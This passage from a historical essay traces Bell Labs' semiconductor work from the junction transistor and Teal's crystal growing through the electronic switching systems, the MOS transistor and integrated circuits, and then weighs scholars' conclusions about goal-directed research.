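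The junction transistor might well have come soon without Shockley. Holonyak remembered Bardeen saying in the 1980s that he and Brattain had planned to work on such a device as soon as they finished their patents, but found that Shockley had already claimed the subject with the company's patent attorney. Kelly had ordered the two men to work only on the patents, so Shockley could pursue the device without competition from them.

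### Timing the holes

In July 1948 Haynes and Shockley measured injected carriers directly. They injected holes at one point on a thin piece of n-type germanium, applied an electric field along it, and timed their drift to a collector farther along. The direction of the drift showed that the carriers were positive. Their speed in a given field gave a mobility of about 1,200 square centimeters per volt-second. At that mobility, holes in a field of 20 volts per centimeter travel 2 millimeters in about 8 microseconds.

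The experiment confirmed that injection happened in the way Shockley's transistor needed. It also gave the laboratory a way to measure the lifetime of the holes, because holes disappear as they drift and fewer arrive when the trip takes longer. In the germanium that Haynes first used, they lasted about 10 microseconds.

Meanwhile Shockley worked out the theory. The company applied for his patent on June 26, 1948, and the Computer History Museum's *1948* dates his long paper on p-n junctions and junction transistors to July 1949. He spent most of that year on *Electrons and Holes in Semiconductors*, a book based on his lectures at Bell Labs that came out in 1950. Nelson writes that the theory of the junction transistor essentially was the invention, because Shockley predicted the device before anyone built it. Although the research was aimed at the transistor, the same theory also led to better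 rectifiers and later to the Bell solar battery.

### Teal's single crystals

In 1948 everyone used polycrystalline germanium, a mass of small crystals oriented in different directions. Minority carriers did not last long in it. Gordon Teal, who had made the silicon films for Shockley's failed amplifier, wanted to replace it with large single crystals, in which the rows of atoms run unbroken from end to end.

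Teal had written his doctoral thesis on germanium around 1930, when the element had no practical use, and he liked it partly for that reason. *The Materiality of Microelectronics* (Lécuyer and Brock, 2006) reports that within a month of the point-contact transistor he began sending memos proposing a program to grow very pure single crystals. Shockley had not yet revealed the junction transistor, so Teal could not have worked backward from its requirements. He argued instead from the vacuum tube, which Arnold and Langmuir had improved by removing the last traces of gas. This had also made the tube's behavior much easier to understand. Teal expected that removing impurities and the boundaries between crystals would do the same for the transistor.

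Shockley turned him down. Polycrystalline germanium was plentiful, while single crystals would be expensive and difficult to make, and Shockley thought anyone who needed a uniform piece could cut one out of an ordinary ingot. He was not alone in his doubts. Huff calls the use of single crystals "very controversial" in those years.

Teal got his chance in the fall of 1948 through John Little, a mechanical engineer who needed a thin germanium rod for an unrelated job. Teal (1991), in *Oral-History:Gordon K. Teal*, recalled telling Little as they caught a bus that he could pull such a rod from molten germanium, and that it would also be a single crystal. They sketched the apparatus during the three-mile ride and had their first crystals two days later, on October 1. They had not asked permission, and Teal's department still expected him to spend most of his time on the chemistry of a component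 for a new telephone handset.

Their crystal puller melted germanium in a graphite crucible. A small seed crystal, hanging from a rod, touched the surface of the melt, and a motor drew it slowly upward, commonly at 0.19 inches (about 5 millimeters) per minute. Germanium atoms froze onto the bottom of the seed in line with the atoms already there, so the solid germanium grew as one crystal. In the improved version, jets of hydrogen cooled the growing crystal and helped control its width, and a bell jar full of hydrogen kept contaminants out. Jan Czochralski had pulled metal crystals in a similar way in 1918, but his did not have to be nearly as pure.

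In early 1949 Haynes repeated his experiment with Teal's crystals. Lécuyer and Brock report that the lifetime was about 140 microseconds, 14 times longer than before, while Teal spoke of improvements of 20 to 100 times. Even a 14-fold increase makes a large difference to a transistor. For holes with the mobility that Haynes and Shockley measured, it raises the diffusion length *L* from about 180 micrometers to about 660 micrometers. In a p-n-p transistor with a rather thick base of 250 micrometers, the current gain would rise from less than 1 to about 14.

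### How much did managers resist?

Accounts of the resistance vary. A memorial tribute, the National Academies' *Gordon K. Teal*, says that his supervisors eventually let him grow crystals, but only after normal working hours, and that he and Little kept the equipment on wheels so they could roll it into a closet each night. The Computer History Museum's *1951* also describes little support from management. But Teal remembered that Jack Morton, who headed the development of the transistor into a product, agreed in December 1948 to his request for money to build a second puller, only two months after the first crystals. Riordan and Hoddeson date Morton's support to late 1949, but they may be referring to the later work on junctions. Lécuyer and Brock, like Teal, place Morton's approval before Teal's work in the first half of 1949.

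Sources also disagree about when Shockley came to favor single crystals. Teal complained that Shockley kept wasting his time on polycrystalline material for several years. Lécuyer and Brock write that by the middle of 1949 everyone on the research side was convinced of the value of single crystals, Shockley most of all. Their date is more plausible, because Haynes worked for Shockley and had made the decisive measurement only months before. By 1952 Shockley was writing that for several years "practically all advances" in the laboratory's transistor work had depended on single crystals.

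For most of 1948 the laboratory neglected the idea of using single crystals, and Shockley opposed it for perhaps a year and a half. That is not very long, but Shockley should have been the first to see the need. He knew better than anyone that a junction transistor depends on minority carriers crossing the base, yet he turned down the material that would help them cross. In his defense, he and Haynes were testing whether injection happened at all, and a good piece cut from an ingot was enough for that. Nobody had yet measured how much longer carriers lasted in a single crystal.

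The junction transistor needed very pure and orderly crystals. Teal proposed such crystals before he could have known about the device, and he made the first ones without permission. Nelson's account makes it sound as though the laboratory saw the need and then met it. He writes that the need led people in several departments to intensify their research, and he lists Teal and Little's method among the results.

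Teal did reason backward from a goal, though. He wanted a better transistor, asked what was wrong with the material, and concluded that he had to get rid of the crystal boundaries. He could do this partly because he had spent years on germanium out of curiosity. He said he had thought several times about pulling a germanium crystal because it would be interesting, but had never had a good enough reason until the transistor. The theory of the junction transistor then helped persuade everyone else, because it made carrier lifetime an obvious property to compare.

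### Pfann's zone refining

A single crystal can still contain impurities, and researchers had to remove these before they could add the right ones in measured amounts. When molten germanium freezes, most impurities tend to stay in the liquid, so the first part to freeze is purer than the rest. Robert Hall of General Electric purified germanium this way. He let a bar freeze from one end, cut out the purer part, melted it and repeated the process, which he found laborious.

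William Pfann, a Bell Labs metallurgist, found a way to avoid the cutting. In zone refining, a heater melts a short section of a long bar and moves slowly from one end to the other. Germanium melts at the front of the molten zone and freezes again behind it, leaving many of its impurities in the liquid, which carries them along. If the freezing solid takes up impurities at only a tenth of their concentration in the liquid, one pass leaves the end where the heater started with about a tenth of its original impurity. More passes clean the bar further, and only the far end, where the impurities collect, has to be removed. Hall, in *Oral-History:Robert N. Hall*, called it a very ingenious idea and said he wished he had thought of it.

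### Morton's group and the first junction transistors

Morton's development group started in 1948, shortly after the first transistor. Bell Labs had a rule that researchers should stop at a simple working model and leave the rest to development engineers, and the transistor still needed a great deal of work at that stage. Nelson reports that early transistors were all built by hand and could change their behavior when someone slammed a door, and that the laboratory spent more on making them reliable and cheap to produce than on the research that led to them.

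The rule kept researchers from spending years on manufacturing problems, but it did not cleanly separate research from development. Teal's crystals mattered enormously for research, yet it was Morton, who was responsible for development, who funded his puller. Teal had sold him the idea mainly as a source of uniform material for large-scale manufacture. If Teal could have asked only Shockley, the crystals would probably have taken longer.

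By 1950 Teal was working with another chemist, Morgan Sparks, and a technician, Ernest Buehler, on growing a whole transistor inside one crystal. They began pulling a crystal from molten n-type germanium, then dropped in a small pellet containing enough p-type impurity to outweigh the n-type impurity already there, so the next stretch of crystal came out p-type. A second pellet turned the melt back to n-type. The crystal then had n, p and n layers, and the length they pulled between pellets set the thickness of the p-type base. Because each pellet added to the impurity already in the melt, the last layer contained the most. This made it a good emitter, because a heavily doped n-type region sends many electrons into the base while few holes flow back the other way.

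On April 20, 1950, they demonstrated an n-p-n transistor to Fisk, Morton and other managers, and Shockley noted the event in the margin of his disclosure of January 1948. Histories usually date the first reliable junction transistor to 1951. Bardeen pointed out to Holonyak that early junction transistors were much slower than point-contact transistors, which could work at about 30 million cycles per second. Carriers in a junction transistor need time to diffuse across the base, and that time grows with the square of the base's width.

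The next improvements were a better material, silicon, and thinner layers. Germanium transistors amplified poorly above about 90 degrees Celsius, whereas silicon ones could work at about 150. But silicon melts at a much higher temperature than germanium, and when molten it reacts with almost any container. Teal and Buehler used a quartz crucible, and in May 1952 they announced single crystals of silicon, including one with a p-n junction. In a nearby laboratory, Calvin Fuller was learning to make very thin layers by diffusing impurity atoms into a crystal from a hot gas. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor*, his work was going so well by December 1953 that Shockley began assembling a team to make silicon transistors by diffusion.

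Bell Labs underestimated Teal's usefulness even after it had accepted his crystals. He repeatedly asked for a larger group, but his superiors refused because they did not think he was suited to management. At the end of 1952 he left to set up a research laboratory at Texas Instruments in Dallas. In April 1954 his team there made what became the first commercial silicon transistor by growing the junctions in the crystal.

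### Bardeen and Brattain shut out

The transistor narrowed the semiconductor group's research. In 1945 its members could study almost anything about semiconductors. Nelson found that after 1947 they focused much more on minority carriers and transistors, and that semiconductors probably took a larger share of the solid-state group's budget.

Shockley barred Bardeen and Brattain from working on the junction transistor, which they saw as a continuation of their own work. In the fall of 1948 he moved them to a different floor to study the surfaces of point-contact transistors. When Bardeen objected, Shockley offered him a transfer to Morton's development group or to radio engineering with Ohl. Bardeen complained to Ralph Bown, the director of research, who said that Shockley was in a highly emotional state and that the trouble would pass. Bardeen concluded that the managers wanted to let Shockley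 do as he liked.

A definite target may make this kind of conduct more likely, since a manager with a clear goal has a reason to assign problems. But Shockley's conduct came at least as much from wanting credit. A manager who only wanted a junction transistor quickly would hardly have excluded the theorist who had first explained how holes make a transistor amplify. The group built the device without Bardeen, and there is no way to tell how much sooner they would have built it with him.

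In early 1950 Bardeen stopped working on the problems Shockley had left him and returned to superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold metals. In March 1951 Fisk moved him and Brattain out of Shockley's group and put them under Morgan, but Bardeen still left for the University of Illinois that year. By 1954, according to the summary of Hoddeson's interview with Morgan, the solid-state group that Kelly had set up in 1945 had scattered. Shockley, Bardeen and Brattain shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1956 (Nelson incorrectly gives 1952). By then Shockley had also left, to start a company in California to make silicon transistors.

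## 1952 to 1976: how far tubes and relays were replaced

Kelly had wanted solid devices to take over two jobs in the telephone network, amplifying speech and connecting calls. By 1951 the laboratory had transistors that could in principle do both. In June 1958 Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, introduced an issue of its magazine that marked the transistor's tenth anniversary. He reported that almost a third of the laboratory's work for the telephone system went into building a new technology around the transistor. Some of the new equipment was in service, but much was still in development, and he expected it to replace the older kind "in time."

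### Tubes

AT&T first put transistors into telephone service in 1952, in equipment for dialing long-distance calls directly. But when the first transatlantic telephone cable opened in 1956, every repeater on the ocean floor used tubes.

The main crossing had 102 repeaters with three tubes in each. Raising a repeater from deep water was extremely expensive, so the engineers wanted the cable to run for about twenty years without repair. For a 90 percent chance that none of the 306 tubes would fail in that time, each tube's risk of failure could be only about one in 2,900. The laboratory had tested tubes of this type for many years, and some had been working on the sea bed between Florida and Cuba since 1950. No transistor was yet nine years old. Transistors should eventually outlast tubes, because they have no filament to burn out, and Kelly listed "indefinite life" among their advantages.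 But he added that reaching that goal would take much more research and development. The first transatlantic cable with transistors in its repeaters opened in 1970, a quarter of a century after Kelly set up the solid-state group.

Tubes also lasted on land. When Nelson wrote his study, around 1960, dollar sales of tubes were still roughly double those of transistors. Transistors could not yet match tubes at high frequencies or high power, and heat affected them more. Tubes were cheaper for most jobs where size and efficiency did not matter much, and competition from the transistor had pushed their makers to improve them. Nelson's figure probably overstates how much new equipment used tubes, since some of the tubes sold must have replaced burned-out ones, but it still shows that transistors were far from replacing tubes.

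Nelson thought the transistor had done most for products that had been uneconomical with tubes. His main example is the compact computer, but he also mentions hearing aids, portable radios, satellites, and aircraft navigation and bombing equipment. Kelly's figures for heating power help explain why. The most common tubes each needed between 0.5 and 5 watts just to heat the cathode, the part that gives off electrons. Twelve tubes, as on the first transcontinental line, would need 6 to 60 watts, a small expense for a telephone company. A computer with 10,000 tubes would need 5 to 50 kilowatts, plus cooling equipment. So the transistor saved far more in a machine with thousands of amplifying parts packed together than in a line with a few parts hundreds of miles apart.

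The telephone system also had less to gain because it already worked. Kelly wrote that by the time the transistor was invented, it was technically possible to connect any two people in the world by telephone. New science could therefore mostly make the service cheaper or better, or add to it. A transistor repeater had to outperform tube repeaters that engineers had been improving for forty years, while a pocket radio had no tube version to compete with. The device Kelly had aimed for was enormously valuable, but most of its early value was outside the telephone network he had in mind.

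### The exchange at Morris

Replacing relays took longer and was done outside the solid-state group. Another group at the laboratory began studying electronic exchanges soon after the war, and a new development organization took over the work in 1953. A special issue of the laboratory's magazine, Bell Laboratories Record (1965), gives the engineers' account.

By the 1940s, some relays in an exchange formed the path that carried speech from one line to another, and others decided which path to use. If two relay contacts are wired one after the other, current flows only when both are closed, and if they are side by side it flows when either is, so engineers could combine them to make quite complicated decisions. But relays were so slow that the most modern exchanges, called crossbar exchanges, needed up to ten sets of this control equipment working at once to keep up with the calls. Electronic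 circuits were a thousand to ten thousand times faster, so one set could handle a whole exchange. W. Keister, one of the engineers, wrote that vacuum tubes fell far short of the cost and reliability required, and that the transistor made such a system practical.

In 1960 the laboratory tried out an electronic exchange with 435 lines in Morris, Illinois. Its most important feature was a stored program. In a crossbar exchange the wiring determined what happened on each call, and changing a service could mean rewiring a great deal of equipment. At Morris the instructions were in a memory, so engineers could change what the exchange did by changing the program. The control checked each line every few milliseconds and compared its state with the last one recorded. If a customer had just picked up the receiver, the control looked up the next step, which was to send a dial tone. It handled dialing,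 ringing and hanging up in the same way.

Replacing each mechanical part with an electronic one would have dealt with Kelly's complaint about the upkeep of relays, but R. W. Ketchledge, who worked on the new system, thought this would have been "a trivial application of electronic technology." The larger gain came from designing a different kind of exchange around the speed of the new parts.

### A path for speech

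The engineers used electron-beam tubes for the memories of the Morris exchange and more than 23,000 gas tubes for its speech path, because solid-state devices were not reliable enough for every part when the design began. A gas tube blocks current until the voltage across it is high enough to break down the gas, and then conducts. The tubes worked well throughout the trial, but they could not carry the direct current that powers a telephone or the strong signal that rings its bell.

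The engineers next considered a solid switch, the four-layer diode, which has p, n, p and n layers in one crystal. Like a gas tube, it blocks current until the voltage reaches a certain level, then lets it through. It was probably the closest anyone had come to the solid relay that Kelly wanted. Shockley believed in it so strongly that he made it the main project of his new company in California. But when the Bell engineers studied it in a smaller piece of switching equipment, they found it had the same trouble with ringing and direct current as the gas tubes.

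For the first commercial system, the engineers went back to metal contacts, so its switching network was no longer all-electronic. The switch they developed, the ferreed, has two thin magnetic reeds in a sealed glass tube between plates of a magnetic alloy. A short pulse of current magnetizes the alloy, and the reeds close and stay closed without further power until another pulse releases them. A. Feiner and W. S. Hayward, in the Bell System Technical Journal's *No. 1 Electronic Switching* (1964), credit the ferreed with resolving the early difficulties of all-electronic networks.

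Control logic had been easier to replace because its designers could choose the signals. A logic circuit only has to distinguish two voltages, which can be as low as suits the transistors, and each circuit sends out a fresh signal, so small losses do not add up. The speech path had to carry whatever existing telephones required. A telephone bell of that period needed about 90 volts at 20 cycles per second, whereas Kelly gave 10 volts as a common supply voltage for transistors and 50 as a rare one. Speech also had to pass through eight switches in a row, in both directions, without fading or distortion. Metal contacts meet all these requirements easily when closed, and they block all signals when open.

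Cost also mattered because the speech network needed many switches for every customer, whereas one control served the whole exchange, so a few extra cents per switch would have added up. The transistor's great advantage, its speed, was of little use there because customers are satisfied with a connection that takes tenths of a second. Inertia, which had spoiled AT&T's early mechanical repeater, was not a problem for the reeds because a switch only has to move at the beginning and end of a call.

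The engineers first used semiconductors to control the ferreeds, but found that the extra speed was wasted and replaced the diodes with ordinary relays to save money. Every exchange had two copies of its control in case one failed. At Morris, relays switched between the copies, but this took tens of milliseconds, long enough to lose part of a number that somebody was dialing, so the new system used electronic gates instead.

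The No. 1 Electronic Switching System, or No. 1 ESS, opened in Succasunna, New Jersey, on May 30, 1965. It contained hundreds of thousands of transistors and diodes, but metal contacts still connected every call. W. A. Mac Nair, the vice president in charge, was proud that the designers had started from the requirements, with no particular apparatus in mind, and then chosen the parts. He was an executive celebrating a finished project and may have made the process sound more orderly than it was, since Keister admitted that only the stored program had survived the Morris trial intact. But Mac Nair's description fits the choices that Ketchledge explained. The switching engineers' goal was a working exchange, so they were free to use metal contacts. If their goal had been to get rid of relays, they might have spent years more on the four-layer diode.

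### Twenty years, then eleven more

Mac Nair counted twenty years of organized effort and called it the largest sustained development toward a single goal that Bell Labs had ever undertaken for the telephone system. Keister mentioned "millions of man hours." The only dollar figure comes from a poor source, *The History of ESS*, which telephone hobbyists passed around under the pseudonym Lex Luthor. *The History of ESS* gives 4,000 man-years and $500 million, against an early estimate of $45 million. The labor figure is believable, because 4,000 years at 2,000 hours each is eight million hours, in line with Keister. The money comes to $125,000 per man-year, too much for salaries alone in the 1960s, so if the total is right it must include equipment, manufacturing or other costs.

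Even if $500 million is several times too high, development cost far more than the research. Nelson estimated that the whole solid-state group had cost about half a million dollars a year, so $500 million would have funded it for about a thousand years, ignoring inflation.

By May 1976, more than 650 No. 1 ESS exchanges were in service, according to *Remreed Switching Networks for No. 1 and No. 1A ESS* (1976). The improved speech network the article introduced still used reeds.

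That year the company also began to switch long-distance calls without metal contacts. *No. 4 ESS* (Spencer, 1977) describes the digital switching system, which opened in Chicago in January 1976 and in Kansas City, Jacksonville and Dallas by December. Equipment at the edge of the exchange measures the voice current 8,000 times a second and turns each measurement into an eight-digit binary number. Numbers from many calls take turns on the same wire, with a time slot for each call. To connect two callers, the exchange stores each number that arrives in one caller's slot and sends it out in the other's, in both directions.

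Digital switching therefore removed the difficulty with the speech path. Transistors now had to handle only ones and zeros, as they had in the control since Morris, instead of passing a delicate, varying current through switch after switch. The No. 4 ESS also had an easier task than the No. 1, because it connected exchanges to one another and had no customers' telephones to ring or supply with current. Bell's first digital exchange for local lines did not open until 1982.

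Spencer traces the research behind the system to the 1950s and dates preliminary development to 1968. He calls the system the largest single development the Bell System had ever undertaken, as Keister had earlier said of the No. 1 ESS. He also argues that the system would have been difficult or impossible to develop if one company had not done the research, made the equipment and run the network. He may be right, but the government was suing to break up AT&T when he wrote, so the company had a strong interest in the argument.

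### Shockley's field effect, fifteen years later

By 1955 the laboratory had found a way around the surface states that had helped make Shockley's 1945 amplifier fail. In the anniversary issue of the laboratory's magazine, Morgan Sparks described a field-effect transistor that used a p-n junction in place of Shockley's metal plate. Raising the reverse voltage on the junction widens its layer of crystal with almost no mobile charge, which narrows the channel for current through the rest of the crystal. Because the field begins inside the crystal, electrons trapped at the surface can't block it.

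Shockley's original arrangement, with the plate outside the crystal, would not work until the crystal's surface could be improved. Surfaces also caused trouble in ordinary transistors. Morris Tanenbaum, who made a silicon transistor at Bell Labs in January 1954 with the technician Ernest Buehler, described the "friendly effect" in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History Panel on Silicon Research and Development at Bell Telephone Laboratories* (2008). If someone waved a hand near an unprotected germanium transistor, the curves on the oscilloscope moved as if waving back. Manufacturers had to seal transistors in metal or ceramic cases to keep the air around them constant.

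In 1955 Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick of Bell Labs found that a thin layer of silicon oxide could act as a stencil. Impurity atoms from a hot gas entered the silicon only through windows etched in the oxide. M. M. Atalla's group then studied what the oxide did to the silicon surface beneath it. *Key Steps to the Integrated Circuit* (Melliar-Smith, Haggan and Troutman, 1997) explains that the group suspected oxide grown under very clean conditions would both reduce the number of surface states and keep out contamination. By 1959 the group had data that supported this, although the process was hard to control or repeat.

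Atalla and Dawon Kahng put a metal contact on top of such an oxide and applied a voltage. The field reached the silicon and formed a thin conducting layer there, and by 1960 they had a working metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor. The oxide left far fewer states to trap electrons, and it could withstand a much stronger field than air. A good oxide can withstand a million volts per centimeter. A field that strong draws in about 2 × 10¹² electrons per square centimeter, more than a hundred times as many as the strongest field possible in air.

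Shockley's idea worked fifteen years after he had it. The group that made it work was studying how to improve and protect silicon surfaces, and it used an oxide that others had developed for making junction transistors.

Bell Labs did little with the MOS transistor, because it was slow and nothing in the telephone system urgently needed it. Melliar-Smith and colleagues write that in the early 1960s MOS transistors could not compete with junction transistors in performance, so the decision was reasonable if one compared the two as single parts. But a MOS transistor is simpler to make and takes up less space, which matters a great deal when putting thousands of them on one piece of silicon. Engineers at RCA and Fairchild Semiconductor took it up.

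### The integrated circuit

An integrated circuit, or chip, has many transistors and their connections on a single piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments wrote down the idea in July 1958 and had built a simple version by the end of August, joining the parts with fine wires. In January 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild proposed making the connections from a thin metal film laid over the oxide. Noyce had led the eight employees who left Shockley's company in 1957 to found Fairchild, while Shockley continued to work on the four-layer diode.

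Noyce's version relied on the planar process developed by his colleague Jean Hoerni. Bell's best transistors rose from the silicon like small plateaus, which left the edges of their junctions exposed to dust and fingerprints that could ruin them. Hoerni kept the transistor flat and left the oxide in place over the junctions. Melliar-Smith and colleagues point out that Bell Labs had already developed every step he used. Although other companies made the chip, Michael Riordan, the historian who led the 2008 panel, estimated there that Bell people had developed about 90 percent of the silicon technology in the chips of the 1960s.

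Riordan has argued that Bell was slow to adopt integrated circuits because telephone equipment had to last for decades, which led the laboratory to concentrate on separate components with extremely long lives. Exchanges did need such reliable components. In an exchange with 200,000 transistors and diodes, each failing on average once in a thousand years, something would still fail about four times a week. The Succasunna engineers considered such failure rates, and reliability was the clearest reason they chose a magnetic memory over an improved version of the Morris tube memory.

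People who thought this way had good reason to distrust chips. In the early years, only 20 percent of a factory's transistors might work. A circuit of ten such transistors works only if all ten do, which would happen about once in ten million tries if faults were random. Wear seemed to pose the same problem, since a chip with a hundred transistors would have a hundred chances to fail.

Melliar-Smith and colleagues show that this was wrong because faults clustered rather than occurring at random, leaving large areas of a silicon wafer practically perfect. If half of a wafer is bad and the other half flawless, half of the single transistors work, and so do nearly half of the small ten-transistor circuits. Reliability also did not fall as people had feared.

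Their account also weakens Riordan's case somewhat, because developers throughout the industry shared these worries. The article appeared in Bell Labs' own journal, but its point about the wider industry is plausible. It does not explain why Texas Instruments and Fairchild went ahead anyway. Part of the reason is that they had different customers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American military wanted miniature electronics and would pay for them, and the first chips made sense only for buyers who cared about size above almost everything else. A telephone exchange fills a building, so its control equipment did not need to be tiny. A 1956 antitrust settlement also kept AT&T's manufacturing arm from selling parts on the open market, so Bell could not profit much from chips that its own network did not need.

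The integrated circuit also came too late for Bell's new switching system. In the fall of 1959, months after Noyce proposed his version, the switching engineers committed to opening the No. 1 ESS by the middle of 1965. It was the largest project in the laboratory's history, and integrated circuits were still too new to rely on.

General caution is a less convincing explanation. Jack Morton, who ran transistor development, pushed hardest for silicon at Bell Labs when germanium was still much easier to work with. According to Tanenbaum, Morton cut short a business trip in Europe in 1955 when he heard how well the new silicon transistors worked, and came straight back to expand the effort. A chip was harder to recognize as progress than a better transistor, because it made separate transistors unnecessary.

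Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* describes the single transistor as the last stage of an older tradition of building circuits from individual parts. Kelly's target belonged to that tradition, since a solid replacement for a tube replaces one part with another. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* considers the laboratory's concentration on telecommunications the key to Bell's dominance and also the reason that dominance did not last. The demand for long life therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Bell judged new devices by what they would do for the telephone network, and in 1960 neither the chip nor the MOS transistor did much for it.

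Computer memory, which needs huge numbers of identical transistors, used both inventions. In the 1970s Intel, which Noyce had co-founded, sold a MOS memory chip that fitted the same socket as a fast Fairchild chip made with junction transistors. Intel had shrunk its transistors enough to compete on speed, and they were easier to make than Fairchild's.

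## 1962 to the present: what scholars conclude from the case

Nelson published his study in 1962, when tubes still outsold transistors and three years before the No. 1 ESS opened. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and wanted to know how a company should decide which basic research to pay for. Economists could use demand and development cost to explain fairly well why inventors work on a definite product, such as a cotton picker. They could explain much less about research like Bell's, where nobody could specify the product in advance.

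### Nelson's case against choosing a device

Nelson's argument starts from the order in which the amplifier designs appeared. Shockley's group began with the field-effect amplifier, which failed. The surface experiments that followed led to the point-contact transistor, and the attempt to explain that device led to the junction transistor. Nelson found no sign that anyone had listed the possible designs and picked the best by calculation. Nobody clearly saw the junction transistor as an option before the surface experiments, so Nelson thinks it would also be wrong to say that they made it look more promising.

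Later history strengthens this point. Nelson considered the junction transistor the most successful of the three, and in 1962 it was. But most modern chips use MOS transistors, which work by the field effect. Even a manager in 1948 who knew everything that would happen in the next ten years would have ranked the field-effect transistor last.

Nelson concludes that when a project may lead to many useful things and nobody can tell which, a company should judge it by how likely it is to produce a large advance in understanding in a field where the company could use one. The company should not justify the project by any single use. This only works for a company with a wide range of products, because a small firm cannot count on being able to use whatever the research finds. Nelson thinks basic research makes no sense at all for many organizations.

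Nelson would leave the choice of projects to the scientists doing the work. A good scientist often has a hunch before being able to put it into words, so a director who demands reasons may get poor ones. Projects also need help from people nobody could have named beforehand. About thirteen people played a major part in the transistor work at one time or another, some of them outside Shockley's group. Nelson compares the laboratory to a market, in which people leave declining industries for growing ones without being told to. He admits that the comparison is loose, because scientists are motivated by curiosity and reputation and have nothing as clear as prices to guide them.

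Teal's single crystals are a hard case for this view. Shockley was a scientist and closer to the problem than any director, yet he turned the crystals down. The work survived because Teal could take the idea to Morton instead. So part of the value of spreading decisions around may be that a researcher whose idea is rejected can take it to someone else, even if scientists are no better than directors at judging ideas.

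### How Bell steered its scientists

Although this part of Nelson's argument sounds like a defense of curiosity-driven research, he also thought that Bell steered its scientists a good deal, mostly through hiring. When he studied the laboratory, it had about 500 research professionals, none of them geneticists and few of them organic chemists. Bell added posts in fields that looked useful for communications. The researchers worked in the same building as the development engineers and heard about their problems in seminars and in conversation. If someone's interests wandered, managers usually waited to see whether anything came of it, and eventually asked the person to come back or leave. They even asked Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves from the Milky Way, to change his line of research.

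Bell also tended to attract scientists who liked devices, and Nelson considers such people essential. He thinks that if someone with no interest in amplifiers had worked out Shockley's theory of junctions, it would have taken a while for anyone to notice that the theory described an amplifier. Purdue's experience supports this view. Nelson thinks a university could also produce inventions like the transistor, provided that some of its physicists cared about devices.

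Nelson therefore holds both that no single device should justify the program and that the program needed someone who badly wanted a device. These views are compatible because the first concerns managers and the second concerns individual scientists. A manager who spends the whole budget on an amplifier loses it all if the physics allows only better rectifiers, but one scientist can safely concentrate on the amplifier while colleagues work on something else.

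Bell's executives put more emphasis on freedom. Buckley went furthest in his 1949 letter, which held that a director of research must never direct research. In a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society in London, Kelly called the laboratory "an Institute of Creative Technology." He said that it scheduled development but not research, though he also expected research to supply the new knowledge that communications systems would draw on.

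Fisk, who was president by the time of Nelson's study, said the laboratory believed "there is no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business." Of a thousand scientific problems, he said, perhaps a hundred are interesting, but only one or two are truly rewarding to both science and Bell. The laboratory tried to create an atmosphere in which researchers would choose those one or two more or less automatically.

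Fisk's claim is hard to believe if taken literally, because the discovery of the structure of DNA was very good science and did nothing for the telephone system. The claim is much more plausible for physicists whom Bell had chosen partly for their interest in relevant subjects, but Fisk didn't mention this selection.

Executives had a reason to stress freedom, since it helped Bell recruit scientists. Nelson reports that Bell's salaries were not especially high for an industrial laboratory, and that many scientists joined because they would not have to give up academic traditions. He also noticed that people at Bell became defensive when anyone suggested that their basic research had practical motives. Shockley, however, said in his Nobel lecture that the aim of making useful devices had strongly influenced which projects he chose, and that he cared less about whether an experiment was pure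 or applied than about whether it would produce lasting knowledge.

### How much did the amplifier matter?

Later scholars mostly agree with Nelson in rejecting the model in which scientists make a discovery and others then find a use for it. Brooks (1994), who calls this the "pipeline" model in *The relationship between science and technology*, thinks it does happen, as when the discovery of uranium fission led to the atomic bomb, but only rarely. He puts the transistor in a more common category, in which people explore a field because they expect it to be useful, with no specific product in mind. Yet he also says that the hope of a solid amplifier for telephone repeaters clearly motivated the Bell group. Brooks partly resolves this by separating strategy, where managers choose the field, from tactics, where scientists at the bench decide what to do each day. This describes Kelly well, but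 it leaves out Shockley, who worked at the bench and had a very specific product in mind.

Brooks also gives a reason not to plan backward from a goal in too much detail. In 1964 the National Research Council surveyed about 1,900 scientists with doctorates who worked in industry on solid-state physics and electronics. Only 2.5 percent had earned their doctorates in solid-state physics. Most had trained in other areas of physics, especially nuclear physics. Someone planning in 1940 for the future of electronics would hardly have thought of training nuclear physicists.

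Two French scholars give the target the largest role. Lenfle (2019), in *'Out of the dusty labs'. Really ?*, attacked what he called the myth of isolated research at Bell Labs. Lenfle and Petitgirard (2020), in *L'invention du transistor aux Bell Labs ou la création d'une expertise*, argue that Bell's research was closely tied to the rest of the company. They say the application was clear from the start, because a solid amplifier would do the jobs that tubes already did, whereas laboratories often make a discovery and then look for applications. The researchers still had to invent a theory of semiconductors.

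They follow each idea for an amplifier alongside what the group knew at the time and find that the two developed together. For example, the prewar theory of rectification had seemed good enough for copper oxide until Shockley's field-effect amplifier failed. They add that most academic theorists in the 1930s were content with theories of ideal metals, and that interest in impure, imperfect solids came mainly from industry. In their view, aiming for an amplifier led physicists to good questions that universities were neglecting and did not lower the quality of the science.

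This fits Shockley's work after 1945 well. It fits Kelly's prewar program less well, because Lenfle and Petitgirard describe him as setting out in the mid-1930s to explore semiconductors as a replacement for tubes. The physicists he hired then mostly worked on other subjects. *Potential factors in Bell Labs' intellectual progress, Pt. 1*, an online post, makes a more modest claim, suggesting that there was "a degree of backchaining" in everything Bell did. That description seems about right for Kelly's program.

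In *The Discovery-Invention Cycle* (2013), Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel think scholars pay too much attention to the motives behind research. They would rather ask whether it produces new knowledge about the world (discovery) or a new tool (invention), and how each leads to more of both. They trace this through six Nobel Prizes in physics, starting with the one for the transistor. The thin conducting layer in an MOS transistor, for instance, let Klaus von Klitzing discover that the Hall effect changes in exact steps at very low temperatures and in strong magnetic fields. Laboratories now use these steps as a standard of electrical resistance.

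They conclude that how long researchers can keep working toward a goal matters more than why they started. Their six examples cannot really establish this, because all are successes. They would also need to look at programs that gave researchers plenty of time and failed, and at rushed programs that succeeded.

On motives, the records from 1945 support Nelson's view of the group as a whole. They support Lenfle and Petitgirard's view of Shockley.

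### Project Hindsight and TRACES

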